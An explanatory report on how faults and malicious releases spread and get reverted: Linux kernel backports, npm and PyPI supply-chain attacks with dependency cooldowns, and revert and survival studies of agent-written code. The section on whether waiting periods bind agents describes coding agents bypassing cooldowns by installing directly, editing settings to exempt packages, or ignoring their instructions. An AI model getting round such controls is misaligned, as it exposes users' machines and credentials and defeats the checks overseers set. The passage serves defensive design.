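Patch delay alone can mislead because it counts only patches that arrive. A branch that takes only one fix in ten will still have a short delay if it takes that fix promptly. The researchers added the patch rate as a rough check for this.

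| Branch | Patches with long delays |
|---|---|
| Newest long-term branches (5.4, 5.10 and 5.15) | About 5% took more than 100 days |
| Older long-term branches | 15% to 25% took more than 100 days |
| Amazon Linux and Android | About 20% took 100 days or more |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise | About 20% took more than 300 days |
| Arch and Fedora | Almost none took more than 100 days |

Arch and Fedora are fast because they move to a new kernel version every two or three months and get all its fixes automatically. The newer long-term branches also did better in a comparison of only the first year of each branch, so their age doesn't explain all of the improvement.

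Missing tags are associated with late patches. About 30% of the patches in long-term branches arrived out of sequence, meaning that the maintainers had already taken a newer one. Half of these took more than 100 days, while every in-sequence patch took less than 80. Much of that difference follows from the definition, since the maintainers will almost always have taken a newer patch by the time one is 100 days old.

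The tags provide better evidence. In the 5.15 branch, 81% of the patches that arrived in sequence had at least one of the two tags, compared with 26% of the others. But the tags may not account for the whole delay, because the late patches were also more often large, and large patches are harder to adapt.

Some delays had nothing to do with the patches. Ubuntu 18.04 went 144 days without importing any group of fixes from the long-term branches, and its maintainers told the researchers that the company had been busy with other work. During that time, they kept adding urgent security fixes one by one, at about three times the usual rate. Oracle's longest gap was 233 days.

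### More fixes bring more faults

Li and colleagues found that no branch did well on all three measures. Fixes can contain faults of their own, so a branch that takes more fixes also inherits more faults. SUSE Linux Enterprise and Debian show the contrast:

| | SUSE (kernel 5.14) | Long-term branch 5.10 | Debian (kernel 5.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches taken per day | 49.0 | 24.8 | 17.3 |
| New mainline faults inherited | 15.4% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

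SUSE's developers search the main line for patches themselves and take far more than the long-term branches do. Debian's developers take only patches for the parts of the kernel that Debian enables. SUSE took 2.8 times as many patches a day as Debian and inherited 2.3 times the share of faults, so patch rate and fault share rose roughly together. The comparison is imprecise because the kernels differ in age and because SUSE also backports some new features, whose faults are included in the ratio.

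Arch and Fedora are the extreme case. When they move to a new version, they inherit every fault in it, so their ratio is always 100%.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because it measures how many faults a branch inherits, not how long they stay. If a mainline patch from January contains a fault that developers repair in February, a distribution that copies the patch in June can copy the repair on the same day. Oracle's developers apparently check for such repairs, because they fixed 60% to 70% of the faults from individually chosen patches within a day, compared with 3% to 6% for SUSE. In the harm model, Oracle's faults do little harm because they are live so briefly.

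The study predates AUTOSEL's use of large language models. If the models help AUTOSEL find more of the untagged fixes, fewer old faults will stay in the branches, but the additional fixes may introduce more new ones.

### Stable releases that needed repair

In early 2026 the maintainers had to repair several stable releases soon after publishing them:

| Faulty releases | Problem | Repaired releases | What the maintainers did |
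|---|---|---|---|
| 6.12.69 and 6.12.70 | Several regressions | 6.12.71, on 12 February | Added three patches |
| 6.6.125 and one release in each of three other branches | Some machines would not start | 6.6.126 and three others, on 16 February | Reverted one commit |
| 6.6.128, 6.12.75 and 6.1.165 | The kernel would not build for some users | 6.6.129, 6.12.76 and 6.1.166, on 5 March | Reverted one commit |

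In the first case, the patch list in *Linux 6.12.71* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026) shows that the maintainers fixed forward. One of the three patches was needed because an earlier backport had broken the build of a test program, according to OpenNET's *Changelog in Linux kernel 6.12.71* (2026).

The startup failures came from a commit that made the kernel lock each device while looking for a matching driver. Some drivers could not handle the lock, and not all of their fixes had reached the older branches, as Kroah-Hartman explained in *ChangeLog 6.6.126* (2026). The reverts came the same day. One of the faulty releases, 6.12.72, went out at 10:39, and Kroah-Hartman announced 6.6.126 at 17:19. The same commit stayed in the main line for at least another two weeks. Krummrich (2026), in *[PATCH] Revert "driver core*, proposed removing it there on 1 March because one crashed driver could block others.

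In March, the faulty backport called a function that was not available at that point in the older branches' code, according to Levin's *ChangeLog 6.6.129* (2026). In all three cases, a backport caused trouble at least partly because something it depended on was missing. A person or language model reviewing only the patch can easily miss this kind of fault, but building and starting each branch would reveal it.

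Testing had caught the March fault before release. A volunteer, Peter Schneider, reported it in the first release candidate and Levin removed the patch, but the patch reappeared in the final version. Levin (2026), in *Re: [REGRESSION] Linux kernel 6.12.75 fails to compile*, called this his own human error and said that he did by hand many steps that Kroah-Hartman had automated.

Sheffield (2026), another volunteer tester, replied in the same discussion that a poor process was the cause. The first candidate for the 6.6 branch had 375 patches, the second had 956, and the release matched neither. Nobody had tested the repaired releases before publication either. Levin accepted this but considered the risk minor, since each only removed a commit. He asked for evidence that such quick releases had ever caused a regression, and Sheffield replied without giving an example. Reverts carry some risk,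 but waiting for another round of tests would have left users with kernels that didn't build.

These failures were at least easy to notice, whereas a backport that silently corrupted data might go unnoticed for months.

Linaro, an engineering company that runs automatic tests on kernels, provides longer-term counts in Linaro's *LKFT Test Stats*:

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
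| Long-term releases | 211 | 316 | 271 | 212 |
| Regressions | 21 | 110 | 116 | 83 |
| Regressions per release | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Cancelled release candidates | 35 of 265 | 54 of 444 | 34 of 366 | 41 of 292 |

Regressions per release almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. More testing may explain part of the rise, since Linaro ran 1.8 times as many tests in 2025 for about the same number of releases. Linaro also doesn't separate regressions it caught in a release candidate from those that reached users. The 2026 column lists no regressions and no tests, so it can't show whether that spring's problems were unusual.

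Downstream projects adopted these releases at different speeds. Debian packaged the faulty 6.12.69 two days after its release, according to Debian's *accepted linux 61269 1 source into stable security* (2026), and four days before the maintainers published the repair. For Yocto, a project for building Linux systems for specialised devices, Ashfield (2026), in *[meta,scarthgap,04/08] linux-yocto/6.6*, proposed moving to the repaired 6.6.129 on 23 April, seven weeks after its release. Yocto skipped the broken 6.6.128, but it also went without the other fixes in the meantime. Users of software packages also have to choose between updating quickly and waiting, with the added danger that a new version may be malicious.

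### The strain after Copy Fail

Copy Fail exposed a different weakness, the lack of a clear warning to distributions. The fix was public for 24 days before the details came out, so an attacker who recognised its purpose could have worked out the flaw while most older kernels were still vulnerable. A public fix can therefore increase the harm per hour for users who don't have it yet.

Kroah-Hartman argued that the kernel team had given Copy Fail a severity score, which it rarely does, and that distributions should have noticed. Solar Designer (2026), of the security project Openwall, checked this claim in the oss-security thread and found that the team had scored 168 vulnerabilities on the same Saturday, four days before the details became public. Copy Fail scored 7.8 out of 10 and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8, so a distribution that began with the highest scores would not have started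 with Copy Fail.

Solar Designer asked the kernel team to alert distributions directly about the few flaws that matter most, about a week before the details become public. The people who find the flaws would also have to cooperate. The security company Qualys had announced in March that it would report kernel flaws only to the kernel's own security team, because that team and the distributions' mailing list had incompatible rules.

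Even with a warning, someone has to write the backports. Kroah-Hartman wrote that there were "thousands of unfixed CVEs in the older LTS [long-term support] kernels right now" and that the distributions and users who rely on those branches would have to supply working patches. Many of these are probably minor, but Copy Fail shows how hard it is to identify the serious ones.

More serious flaws followed, including Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and a race condition in the code that handles exiting programs. Zack Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, reports Artem Tashkinov's complaint that the maintainers had to publish several releases of the 7.0 branch within days. Some repaired incomplete fixes or regressions, and others responded to flaws that researchers had published without notice. Tashkinov proposed replacing numbered stable releases with a continuous stream of patches. This would save the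 maintainers some work, but it could worsen the problem Sheffield described, because testers would have no fixed version to approve before users received it.

### When the clock stops

Kernel developers prefer to fix a regression by reverting the faulty commit, and their work is largely done once the revert is on the main line. For users, the time to rollback ends only when their own machines run the repaired version.

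A hypothetical example using the dates for Copy Fail shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 machines run the 6.18 or 6.19 branch, 9,000 run older branches, and every owner installs the fix a week after their branch receives it.

| Where the measurement ends | Days after the mainline fix |
|---|---|
| Fix on the main line | 0 |
| Fix in the 6.18 and 6.19 branches | 6 |
| Fix in the older branches | 25 |
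| Fix on the average machine | 30 |

The average on the last line comes from 1,000 machines that wait 13 days and 9,000 that wait 32. It assumes that every owner installs the update, but some devices never receive one.

Qu's median lifetime for kernel faults, 0.7 years, leaves out the time a fix takes to reach users. Adding 100 days for this would lengthen the median by about 40%. A better measure for users would be the share of machines still running the faulty version after 7, 30 and 100 days. Kernel developers can't calculate this from their Git records, which don't show what people have installed.

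If developers catch a fault before it appears in any release or backport, reverting it removes it for almost everyone at once. Once it has been released or backported, developers can still revert it within an hour, but the last copy won't stop running until every distribution and every system owner has acted.

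## How quickly are harmful packages caught, and should users wait before updating?

When an attacker adds malicious code to a popular package, the package registry usually removes the release within hours. Stealthier attacks have lasted weeks or even years. Projects can avoid most short-lived attacks by refusing any release less than a few days old, but this also delays fixes.

### How one release reaches thousands of projects

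Programmers share packages through registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A release then spreads in four steps:

1. A project lists its dependencies, which are the packages it uses, and usually gives each one a version range, such as "1.80 or later, but below 2".
2. A program called a package manager chooses a version within each range. It does the same for the packages that those packages use. It can record its choices in a lockfile, so that later installations use exactly the same versions.
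3. A person, a coding agent or an update bot asks for newer versions. GitHub's bot, Dependabot, opens a pull request for each update, and some projects merge these automatically.
4. The package manager installs the new version on developers' machines and on the servers that build and test the program.

*Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026), in which the security company Semgrep describes its own precautions, gives the example of a project that uses version 1.80.2 of LiteLLM, a Python package. Version 1.80.6 is three weeks old and safe, but an attacker published version 1.80.8 yesterday. The project's allowed version range includes all three, so an ordinary update installs the newest, which is the attacker's.

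A package's malicious code may run during installation, before any program uses the package. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes a July release whose installation script ran a program that stole passwords and keys.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, points out that publishing a release on npm or PyPI also distributes it, so it is available worldwide within seconds. Debian separates the two steps by keeping a new upload in its "unstable" version for 2 to 10 days before moving it to the next stage.

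Checking for updates more often increases the risk of installing a harmful release before it is removed. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that 56% of the update schedules projects set for Dependabot are daily. If a harmful release is available for three hours, a project that checks once a day at a random time has a one in eight chance of checking during those hours, while a project that checks once a week has a one in 56 chance.

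### Attacks that lasted hours and attacks that lasted years

| Attack | Published | Noticed | Available for | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz, a compression program for Linux | 2024 | 5 weeks later | At least 5 weeks | A system ran more slowly than expected |
| Nx, a JavaScript build tool | August 2025 | Within hours | About 4 hours | It collected secrets and sent them out |
| Shai-Hulud, an npm worm | September 2025 | Within a day | About 1 day | It spread to over 180 packages |
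| Second Shai-Hulud worm | November 2025 | Within days | About 3 days | It spread to over 500 packages and posted stolen secrets on GitHub |
| LiteLLM, on PyPI | 24 March 2026, 10:39 UTC | 11:48 | 2 h 59 min | A bug in the malware crashed a machine |
| axios, on npm | 31 March 2026, 00:21 UTC | 00:05, through a planted dependency | 2 h 54 min | Scanners recognised the dependency as malware |
| MALFEX, eight npm packages | From August 2023 | Reported as a campaign in October 2026 | Up to 38 months | Few, with about 1,000 downloads a month |

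A worm here is malware that uses stolen credentials to publish itself in more packages. Semgrep's *Sha1-Hulud* (2025) describes both Shai-Hulud worms, and Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* gives the duration for Nx. The LiteLLM times come from Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* and Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. VPNCentral's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says* reports the axios times from the maintainer's account.

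In both attacks of March 2026, removal took longer than detection. Researchers noticed the LiteLLM malware after 69 minutes, but PyPI took another 110 minutes to block the package. In the meantime, the attackers flooded the public report of the problem with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it.

The axios attacker first published a separate malicious package and then released versions of axios that depended on it. According to Trend Micro, scanners flagged the separate package within six minutes, 16 minutes before the first harmful version of axios appeared, but the package stayed on npm for more than three hours after that. npm might have prevented the attack by blocking the package as soon as scanners flagged it. However, automatic blocking would need very accurate scanners, for the same reason that Google is cautious about automatic reverts.

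The attacks caught within hours were easy to detect because they ran as soon as someone installed the package, and most of them sent stolen credentials over the internet, which scanners look for. The xz attacker spent a long time gaining the maintainer's trust and hid a backdoor that most users would never see in action. It resembled a latent fault, and somebody found it only because it slowed a system down.

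MALFEX probably lasted because few people used its packages. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) counts 40,000 downloads over the whole campaign. The packages hit by the ChainDrop worm in August 2026 had two billion installations a month, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026).

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the broadest measurements. It reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish harmful versions of existing packages. The 41 harmful releases were available for a median of 3.1 hours. The longest known time was 2.5 days, and one release had no known removal time.

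Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious versions of npm packages that had been legitimate before an attack. Public advisories, which warn users about harmful or vulnerable releases, covered 76% of them within a day, 83% within a week and 90% within 30 days. The well-documented attacks therefore make detection look faster than it usually is. But advisories often appear after the malicious version has been removed, so the true detection times may be shorter. Neither set includes undiscovered attacks.

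### The case for waiting

In November 2025, William Woodruff proposed that projects wait before installing new releases, a practice he called a dependency cooldown. In the Semgrep example, a project with a one-week wait would get version 1.80.6 and skip the attacker's day-old release.

Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025, including xz, Nx and Ultralytics. Eight were discovered less than a week after the harmful release, so waiting seven days before updating would have protected users from them. A 14-day wait would have protected them from all but one of the ten. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes Woodruff's conclusion that an "80-90% reduction in exposure" from a free and easy technique "seems hard to beat".

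Ten attacks are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share stopped by a seven-day wait could be anywhere from about half to 94%. But the results are similar or better in Santos-Grueiro's larger dataset, where a one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait, because the longest known time was 2.5 days.

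Package managers have adopted the idea quickly. According to Nesbitt, npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno for JavaScript, pip, uv and Poetry for Python, and Bundler for Ruby all let users set a minimum release age. Rust's Cargo has an experimental version, and the feature is still under discussion for Go, PHP's Composer and Dart. Nesbitt found no discussion of it for Java's Maven and Gradle.

Some tools now wait by default:

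| Tool | Default wait |
|---|---|
| pnpm 11 | 1 day, unless no older release fits the range |
| Dependabot | 3 days, except for security updates |
| Renovate, another update bot, with its "best practices" settings | 3 days, for npm packages |
| Snyk's automatic updates | 21 days, which users can't change |
| Extensions for the VS Code editor | 2 hours for automatic updates, except from certain trusted publishers |

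GitHub announced Dependabot's default delay in July 2026, in a notice that Willison quotes. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 (9%) had set a delay by the end of April 2026. Most of them chose seven days, and none had abandoned the feature. Many had added the delay only after a security tool warned them that it was missing, which suggests that defaults affect what projects do more than persuasion does.

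Checking a release's origin isn't a good substitute for waiting. Many packages carry provenance, a signed record of the automated system that built them. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional pnpm rule that refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for earlier releases. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 harmful releases, but a one-day wait would have kept out 12 of those 17 anyway. The rule also blocked legitimate releases, including a security fix for the package semver that a maintainer had published by hand. An attacker who controls a project's build system can produce valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance.

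### What if everyone waits?

Waiting to update helps only if someone discovers the attack in the meantime. Cal Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first and serve as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". The blog post *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) adds that the evidence for waiting was gathered while most targets updated quickly. If most targets waited, attackers might adapt.

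Woodruff replied that security companies have a financial incentive to find malware as early as possible, so projects that wait benefit from the companies' work rather than from other users' suffering. He also thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to wait.

An invented example shows why it matters who finds the attack. Suppose projects install a harmful release 1,000 times an hour when nobody waits:

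| How people discover the attack | Nobody waits | 90% of projects wait a week |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner finds it after 3 hours | 3,000 installations | 300 installations |
| A victim notices after 3,000 installations | 3,000 installations, in 3 hours | 3,000 installations, in 30 hours |

Waiting a week before updating prevents 90% of the harm if a scanner finds the attack. If a victim has to find it, waiting only shifts the harm to the projects that don't wait, as Paterson argues. If more than about 98% of projects waited, the week would end before anyone noticed the attack, and the projects that had waited would start to install the harmful release too.

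Scanners have caught some real attacks, and victims have discovered others. The axios attack supports Woodruff's view, since scanners flagged the planted package before any axios user could have installed it. The LiteLLM attack is less clear. In a discussion of Paterson's essay on the forum Lobsters, Woodruff listed it among the attacks that scanning companies detected. But according to Integrity360, the security researchers who discovered it were also victims, because they found the malware after it crashed their own system. The xz backdoor was also discovered through its effects on a running system.

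The objection to waiting is stronger for ordinary bugs. Scanners look for malware, so they would miss a release that calculates a tax rate wrongly. Users have to find such a bug themselves, so waiting will mostly change which users are affected.

Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds back every new release for a while. During the delay, scanners could examine the release, and the registry could notify the package's maintainers, who would recognise one they had not made. A queue would protect everyone, including people who had never heard of waiting periods. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publishing away from programmers who are used to it. A small version already exists at gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, which offers a source that holds back new releases for 48 hours.

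Neither method stops an attacker who is patient enough. Malicious code that stays inactive for a month will get past a one-week wait unless a scanner detects it from the code alone.

### Waiting delays security fixes

A new release may also fix a security flaw, in which case the project stays exposed until it updates. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw, as they could with Copy Fail in the Linux kernel, and language models make this faster.

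The risk of waiting to update depends on the project. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested that attackers may find it uneconomic to probe more than 1% of websites a day for a particular flaw. At that rate, a site that waits a week has about a 7% chance of being probed before it updates. Another reader pointed out that web frameworks and consumer apps need security fixes immediately, and that most users can't judge which fixes they need.

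Tools that delay updates usually allow exceptions for urgent fixes. Dependabot skips the wait when an update fixes a flaw with a published advisory, and it makes pnpm and Yarn skip it too. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically when an advisory covers the installed version. Most other tools let users exempt a package or override the wait by hand.

These exemptions work only if someone has published an advisory. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without mentioning it, the fix is delayed like any other release. *On dependency cooldowns* suggests that an attacker could also abuse the exemptions by reporting a flaw in an older version so that projects rush to install a malicious "fix". A reader of Brockmeier's article thought this unlikely, because a security report would draw attention to the release the attacker wanted to hide.

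A sensible policy is therefore to wait about three days before installing routine updates, but to install fixes for known, serious flaws as soon as someone has checked the advisory. Waiting a week instead of three days would have made no difference to the attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. The longer wait might help with obscure packages, whose advisories sometimes took longer to appear.

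### What removal from a registry leaves behind

Removing a release stops new downloads from that registry, but it doesn't remove copies people have already installed or any copies on other registries. Xygeni reports that an automatic process had copied packages infected by the second Shai-Hulud worm to Maven Central, the main registry for Java.

Owners may not be able to tell whether the axios malware ran on their machines, because it replaced its own files with clean ones and a later inspection of the installed package would find nothing wrong. UNU's *When trust becomes a weapon* advises owners to search their build servers' logs for installations during the hours of the attack, and to assume those servers were compromised if they find any. Owners also have to replace every password and key that the malware could have read, since attackers can still use stolen credentials after the package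 is removed.

Users may never receive a warning about a harmful package. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that some of the eight MALFEX packages had no advisory, so tools that compare a project's packages with published advisories would not have flagged those packages.

### How coding agents choose packages

Two studies of public pull requests differ widely on how often agents add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only about 350 of 26,760 agent-written pull requests (1.3%) added a new dependency. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent-written pull requests, and about 24,000 of those changes (45%) were additions. Both used versions of the same data set, AIDev. The studies may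 have defined a new dependency differently, and a few pull requests that each added many packages could explain part of the gap.

The second study also found that, when adding or updating a package, agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.5% of cases and people in 1.6%, often when a fixed version was available. The difference is small in absolute terms and could reflect different kinds of projects and tasks. The agents were also older than those of late 2026.

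Agents often pick old package versions, possibly because they remember them from their training data. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that checks the registry and blocks any version except the latest. Among runs where an agent had used an outdated version, the tool led it to the latest one in 39 of 42 with Anthropic's Opus model and 52 of 54 with a DeepSeek model.

Installing the latest release protects against old vulnerabilities but conflicts with waiting, since that release may be ten minutes old and malicious. A better rule would be to choose the newest version that is at least three days old and has no known vulnerability, with an exception for urgent fixes. A tool could enforce this rule.

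### Do waiting periods bind agents?

A waiting period in a package manager's settings applies to an agent in the same way as to a person, because the package manager chooses the version. But there are several gaps:

- Dependabot's wait covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. An agent that runs an install command itself bypasses it.
- Settings stored in a project may not cover tools that an agent installs outside that project.
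- Some package managers, including Bundler, don't apply the wait to versions already in the lockfile. Recent versions of pnpm do check them if the user has set a wait explicitly.
- An agent that can edit the project's files can usually shorten the wait or exempt a package.

Semgrep added advice about waiting periods to the instructions that its coding agent reads in every project, and says the periods are used more consistently as a result. But an agent can still ignore its instructions. Semgrep also lets its developers add exemptions freely, because it regards the wait as a safe default rather than a strict control. With agents, this means that the agent installing a package can also exempt it from the wait.

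A company can enforce a minimum package age with a control that the agent cannot change. The security company StepSecurity offers a check that rejects pull requests containing npm packages below a minimum age. However, an agent normally installs a package on its own machine before it opens the pull request, and by then an installation script may already have stolen the machine's credentials. A company registry that withholds new releases would prevent the installation if the agent's machine cannot reach the public registry.

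## Is agent-written code reverted more, or caught later, than human code?

It isn't clear that developers revert agent-written code more often than human code. Two large counts found lower revert rates than for human code among the most widely used agents, and higher rates among some others. Agent-written code may need more repairs, but the studies that follow it after the merge disagree, partly because they measure different things. None of these studies measures how long faults in agent-written code go unnoticed.

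### How often developers revert it

The largest comparison is a census from June 2026. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents, such as a line in the commit message that names one. For three agents, they compared how often developers reverted the agent's commits and people's commits in the same projects:

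| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | People's commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider, an open-source agent | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands, an open-source agent | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but agents and people did different work. About 55% of Claude Code's commit messages mentioned fixing a bug, compared with 42% of people's, and a small repair may be less likely to need a revert than a new feature. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands has a higher revert rate because people use it more in new projects, where experiments are common.

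The census data also lack many recent commits. A revert always comes after the commit it undoes, so the revert is more likely to be missing. Khosravani and Mockus argue that this affects agents and people alike, because they compared the two groups in the same projects and periods. But the number of agent commits grew quickly, so they may still be newer on average, which would leave less time for a revert to appear.

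Figures from inside companies come from the code review vendor Greptile. Gupta (2026), in *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, a post by the company's co-founder, counts reverts of pull requests from mid-March to mid-April 2026. The last column below is calculated from the other two:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverts per 1,000 | Number of reverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, from OpenAI | 25,948 | 1.19 | 31 |
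| Claude | 198,969 | 1.80 | 358 |
| People | 674,880 | 2.72 | 1,836 |
| Cursor's background agents | 7,335 | 3.41 | 25 |
| Devin | 11,131 | 3.50 | 39 |

Cursor and Devin had so few reverts that chance could explain why their revert rates are above the human rate, but it can't explain the lower rates for Codex and Claude.

Gupta wondered whether developers were giving agents the easy work, so he compared pull requests by the same developers. Those written by AI were slightly larger, with a median of 171 lines against 143 for those written by people. AI changes were reverted slightly more often than human ones when they touched a single file (3.36 reverts per 1,000 against 2.99), and less often when they touched more than ten (2.57 against 3.57). But size is a poor measure of risk, because a developer might write two lines of payment code by hand and let an agent write 500 lines of tests. Gupta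 acknowledges that people may keep the riskier changes for themselves, and that much of the "human" code may be AI-generated too.

He also counted only reverts that use GitHub's standard branch name, so he missed many that developers made by hand. Greptile had reviewed every pull request in the data, so the rates don't measure how often unreviewed code is reverted.

Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of 33,580 agent-written pull requests, roughly ten times the rates in Gupta's table. This probably isn't a rate of reverts after merging, because a reverting commit inside a pull request usually undoes an earlier step before the merge. The study also appears to use the dataset described in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), which includes unmerged pull requests. However, Oukay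 and colleagues say they study changes that developers reject "after integration", so the figure may include some reverts after merging.

Revert rates ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for GitHub's Copilot. An agent that works in many small commits has more opportunities to include a revert, so this range is weak evidence about quality. The reasons for the reverts are more informative. In 500 reverting commits the researchers read, side effects and needless complexity were as common a reason as code that didn't work, at about 22% each.

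### How to read a hazard ratio

Because reverts are rare, most researchers instead follow each line of code until someone changes or deletes it. They usually report a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agents' lines and people's lines are to be changed or deleted at any given moment, among lines that haven't been yet.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 unchanged human lines change today. A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that 15 of every 10,000 unchanged agent lines change today, and a ratio of 0.8 means that 8 do. If the ratio stays constant over time, it also gives the share of lines that survive:

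**share of agent lines unchanged = (share of human lines unchanged)^(hazard ratio)**

If 80% of human lines are unchanged after six months, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means 72% of agent lines are unchanged, and a ratio of 0.8 means 84% are. The method accounts for censoring, so lines too new to have changed don't count as permanent. Researchers also report a 95% confidence interval for the ratio. If the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference between agent and human code.

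### Does agents' code change sooner?

Studies that follow code after the merge give different answers. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu et al., 2026) covers about 110,000 pull requests. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracks every added line in 182 projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri et al., 2026) looks only for later fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares these studies and describes another by Kraishan.

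| Study | Period after the change | What it follows | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Up to 3 weeks | Lines added by a commit | People's lines stay unchanged more often than any agent's |
| Kraishan | 90 days | Later commits to a pull request's most-changed file | Less rework than people for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor; about the same for Codex and Devin |
| Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | Each added line | Any change: hazard ratio 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45) |
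| Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | Each added line | Corrective changes: hazard ratio 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | Whether a pull request needs a verified fix | 4.5% do, with odds 1.62 times the human odds |

Popescu and colleagues' result may have more to do with the projects than with the agents. According to *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (2026), a blog post about the study, 75% of Codex's pull requests went to projects with no stars, compared with 41% of people's. Many of those are probably personal or early-stage projects, whose owners may rewrite everything often. The size of the difference is also uncertain. The blog post reports that human lines persisted at roughly double the rate of agents' lines, while Rahman and colleagues describe the effects as small.

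Xia and Miller avoid the problem by comparing agents' lines only with human lines in the same project. They found no significant difference in how soon lines changed, but a larger share of the changes to agents' lines were repairs. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Security scanners produced 1.51 times as many serious warnings per line for agents' code, although some of these warnings are false alarms.

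Xia and Miller found a hazard ratio of 1.42 for reverts alone, with an interval from 0.57 to 3.54. Developers might therefore have reverted agents' lines as much as 43% less often than human lines, or up to 3.5 times as often. That range includes the census result for Claude Code, 32% fewer reverts, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Xia and Miller also found that agents' lines changed sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. This is only a correlation, and it barely reached significance. The hazard ratio also counts every kind of change, so it doesn't show that unreviewed code fails more often. Together, the six project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

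Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' odds ratio implies that roughly 2.8% of human pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days. Like Xia and Miller's result, theirs suggests that agents' code needs more repairs soon after the merge than human code does. Neither result shows whether agents did harder or easier work than humans.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

Rahman and colleagues tested how much the choice of method affects the answer. They followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects by the end of July 2025, tracking them until December. They put Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which work under varying degrees of human supervision, in one group, and Devin, to which developers hand whole tasks, in another.

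Their 88 analyses combined different answers to questions such as these:

- **How should a program follow a line?** Some programs follow its line number, so they report a change whenever someone inserts a line above it. In a check by hand, only 36% of the changes found this way were real, compared with 99% for a program that followed the line itself.
- **Which files should count?** Many projects contain code that they copied from elsewhere or generated with a tool. When a project regenerates such a file, every line in it may change at once. Most of these lines were in one file from a human pull request. Including them lowered the agents' hazard ratio from about 0.9 to below 0.4, so agents' code seemed to last far longer.
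- **What should count as one item?** If each line counts once, a pull request with 30,000 lines outweighs hundreds of small ones. The researchers could also give each pull request, or each block of consecutive lines, equal weight.
- **Which human code is the right comparison?** It can come from all the projects or only from the project where the agent worked.

The 88 analyses split evenly between the two groups of agents and between the two comparisons:

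| Agents' code compared with human code | Lasts longer | No significant difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across all projects | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised agents, within the same project | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, across all projects | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within the same project | 0 | 22 | 0 |

For supervised agents, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. In 42 of the 44 analyses, their code was estimated to last longer than human code. To test whether chance could produce this pattern, the researchers shuffled the labels "agent" and "human" 500 times and repeated the analyses. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave as many significant results in the agents' favour.

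The result comes mostly from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects. The data contain only 31 pull requests from Claude Code, too few to draw conclusions about it. Part of the difference may arise because agents are given files that rarely change, such as tests. Adjusting for file type and age made the difference somewhat smaller, but it remained significant when the researchers ignored changes to names, values and formatting.

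### Why the result for Devin keeps changing

One pull request, to a project called pdfme, contained 42% of all Devin's lines, and hardly any of those lines changed. The hazard ratio therefore depends heavily on how much weight that pull request gets:

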